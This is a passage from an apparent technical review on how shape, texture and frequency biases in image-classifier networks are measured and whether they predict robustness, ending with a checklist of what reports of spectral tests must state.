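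### Preference when cues conflict

Burgert and colleagues turned to suppression because they objected to the mixed pictures behind the usual shape bias score. The texture often carries colour and fragments of outline from its source, so a "texture" answer may rest on something other than texture. It also covers both the background and the object, which gives the network more texture than shape to work with. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. The texture's coverage of the background is a weaker explanation for the difference between people and networks, because people saw the same pictures and still followed the shape.

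More generally, they argue that preference differs from reliance. A classifier may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, because texture is more conspicuous in those pictures, and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. The score measures which cue the classifier follows in a conflict, not how much its accuracy depends on each cue, which a suppression test measures.

The score also does not measure how often a network's answers match either cue, and low rates are common. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ImageNet networks with all classes available as answers. On average, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. People also agreed poorly with one another about which texture the pictures showed.

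Kim and colleagues built a replacement that uses separate pictures for shape and texture, and networks do much better on it. But the classes differ between the two cues, with clocks and hourglasses among those for shape, and strawberries and brain coral among those for texture. A higher score for shape could therefore mean that the ten shape classes are easier, so the new measure does not test preference within a single picture either.

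### Does frequency bias predict generalisation?

If networks that favour low frequencies were more robust, a filter test would be an easy way to choose a robust one. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the biases of their 48 networks with their accuracy on ordinary photographs, on corrupted or naturally difficult ones, on sketches and other renditions, and under adversarial attack.

Low-frequency bias correlated with better accuracy only under adversarial attack, and much of that pattern comes from adversarially trained networks. It had no meaningful correlation with the other three measures. High-frequency bias correlated negatively with accuracy under attack and positively with everything else. The positive correlations are easy to misread, because most of the gain came between networks that could not use high frequencies and networks that could use them slightly. Beyond that point, performance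 levelled off or fell.

The definition of the biases also affects the correlations. Suppose two networks both recognise 45% of low-pass pictures, but one recognises 75% of ordinary pictures and the other 60%. Their low-frequency biases are 0.60 and 0.75, so the weaker network appears more biased only because its low-pass accuracy is divided by a lower ordinary accuracy. This lowers the correlation between low-frequency bias and ordinary accuracy, whichever frequencies the networks rely on. Reporting accuracy on filtered pictures alongside the ratio would show how large this effect is.

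Shape bias does not predict generalisation consistently either. Among the 48 networks, a stronger shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues found the same when they varied only the training, but the opposite when they varied only the architecture. A correlation found in one collection of networks may therefore reverse in another.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the frequency preference within the same model. They smoothed the activation functions of CLIP networks, or rescaled the activations in transformers, and then fine-tuned the modified networks. To measure the preference, they gradually blended one frequency band of a picture with the same band of another and recorded how much the network's output changed. They then divided the change for low frequencies by the change for high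 ones. In a CLIP ResNet-50, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely by making the network less sensitive to high frequencies.

Networks with a stronger low-frequency preference did better on unfamiliar kinds of picture and against attacks designed for another network. Networks with a weaker preference did better against attacks designed for them specifically. Among the 48 ResNet-50 networks, by contrast, low-frequency bias was associated with resistance to such attacks. Adversarial training could explain the difference, because it produces both low-frequency bias and resistance, while smoothing the activations produces only the bias.

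### Training networks towards a chosen band

Testing whether frequency reliance causes robustness requires changing the reliance and seeing whether robustness changes too. Shao and colleagues did this by training networks on partly phase-scrambled pictures. Correlations between a network's reliance on particular frequency bands and its resistance to attacks prompted the experiment. The correlation was 0.98 for the human band (28 to 56 cycles per image), 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles, and −0.81 for the top octave. These figures are not independent evidence, because the measure of reliance is each band's share of the attack's power, so a network with a smaller share in the top octave must have a larger share elsewhere.

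They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes, with five runs per condition. One condition kept the phases intact only in the human band, and another only at the lowest frequencies. Two more followed the profiles of Gaussian blurs, which keep the low frequencies and part of the human band. If the human band were the source of robustness, networks trained on that band alone should have done best, followed by those trained with the two blur profiles.

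After training, Shao and colleagues attacked each network at seven strengths, from 1 to 7 grey levels per pixel, and summarised its accuracy as the area under the curve.

| Band with intact phases | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, and lower still with 50% of pictures scrambled |
| Lowest frequencies or blur profiles | Equal or slightly higher |
| Human band in some pictures, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |

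The networks trained on the human band became less robust. The loss of intact training pictures cannot explain this, because the networks in the low-frequency conditions lost just as many and did not become less robust.

Changing which frequency band a network relies on may not make it more robust, because two networks can be sensitive to the same band but extract different information from it. Shao and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing the pictures a network treats as similar with those that produce similar activity in the human brain. Networks trained to imitate the brain matched it better than ordinary networks did, while those trained to rely on a particular band mostly did not. Imitating the brain may therefore change what a network learns, and that change may separately produce robustness and a new frequency profile. The experiment used one small architecture, so it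 does not rule out a larger effect of frequency reliance on robustness in other networks.

Anyone who repeats the experiment should check the centre of the human band, which the published formula puts at 4.5 octaves. Counting the octaves from 1.75 cycles per image, the lowest band in the earlier masking experiment, gives 40 cycles, in the middle of the human band, whereas counting from 1 cycle gives 23 cycles, which is outside it.

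### What a report of such a test must state

Gavrikov and Keuper found that some published comparisons had prepared the test pictures differently for different networks, and that even the software for decoding JPEG files can change the results. A reader can judge a spectral test only if the report gives these details:

- **Pictures:** their source and size in pixels, whether they are grey or colour, and every resizing, cropping or compression step in order.
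- **Manipulation:** the formula, with cutoffs in cycles per image and the amplitude left at the cutoff, or the phase-noise width and the rule for paired components.
- **Side effects:** mean brightness and contrast before and after, the share of clipped pixels, and whether the contrast was rescaled.
- **Scoring:** the number of classes, the chance level, and the rule that turns the network's probabilities into an answer.
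- **Results:** accuracy on originals and at every level of the manipulation, with confidence intervals, the spread of answers over the classes, and how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
- **Training:** whether the classifier had seen similar alterations, including blur or noise among its standard augmentations.
- **Controls:** what the researcher did to separate the missing cue from low contrast, added noise and unfamiliarity.
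- **Claim:** whether the conclusion is that a band is sufficient, that it is necessary, or that the classifier uses it on intact pictures, and which result supports it.
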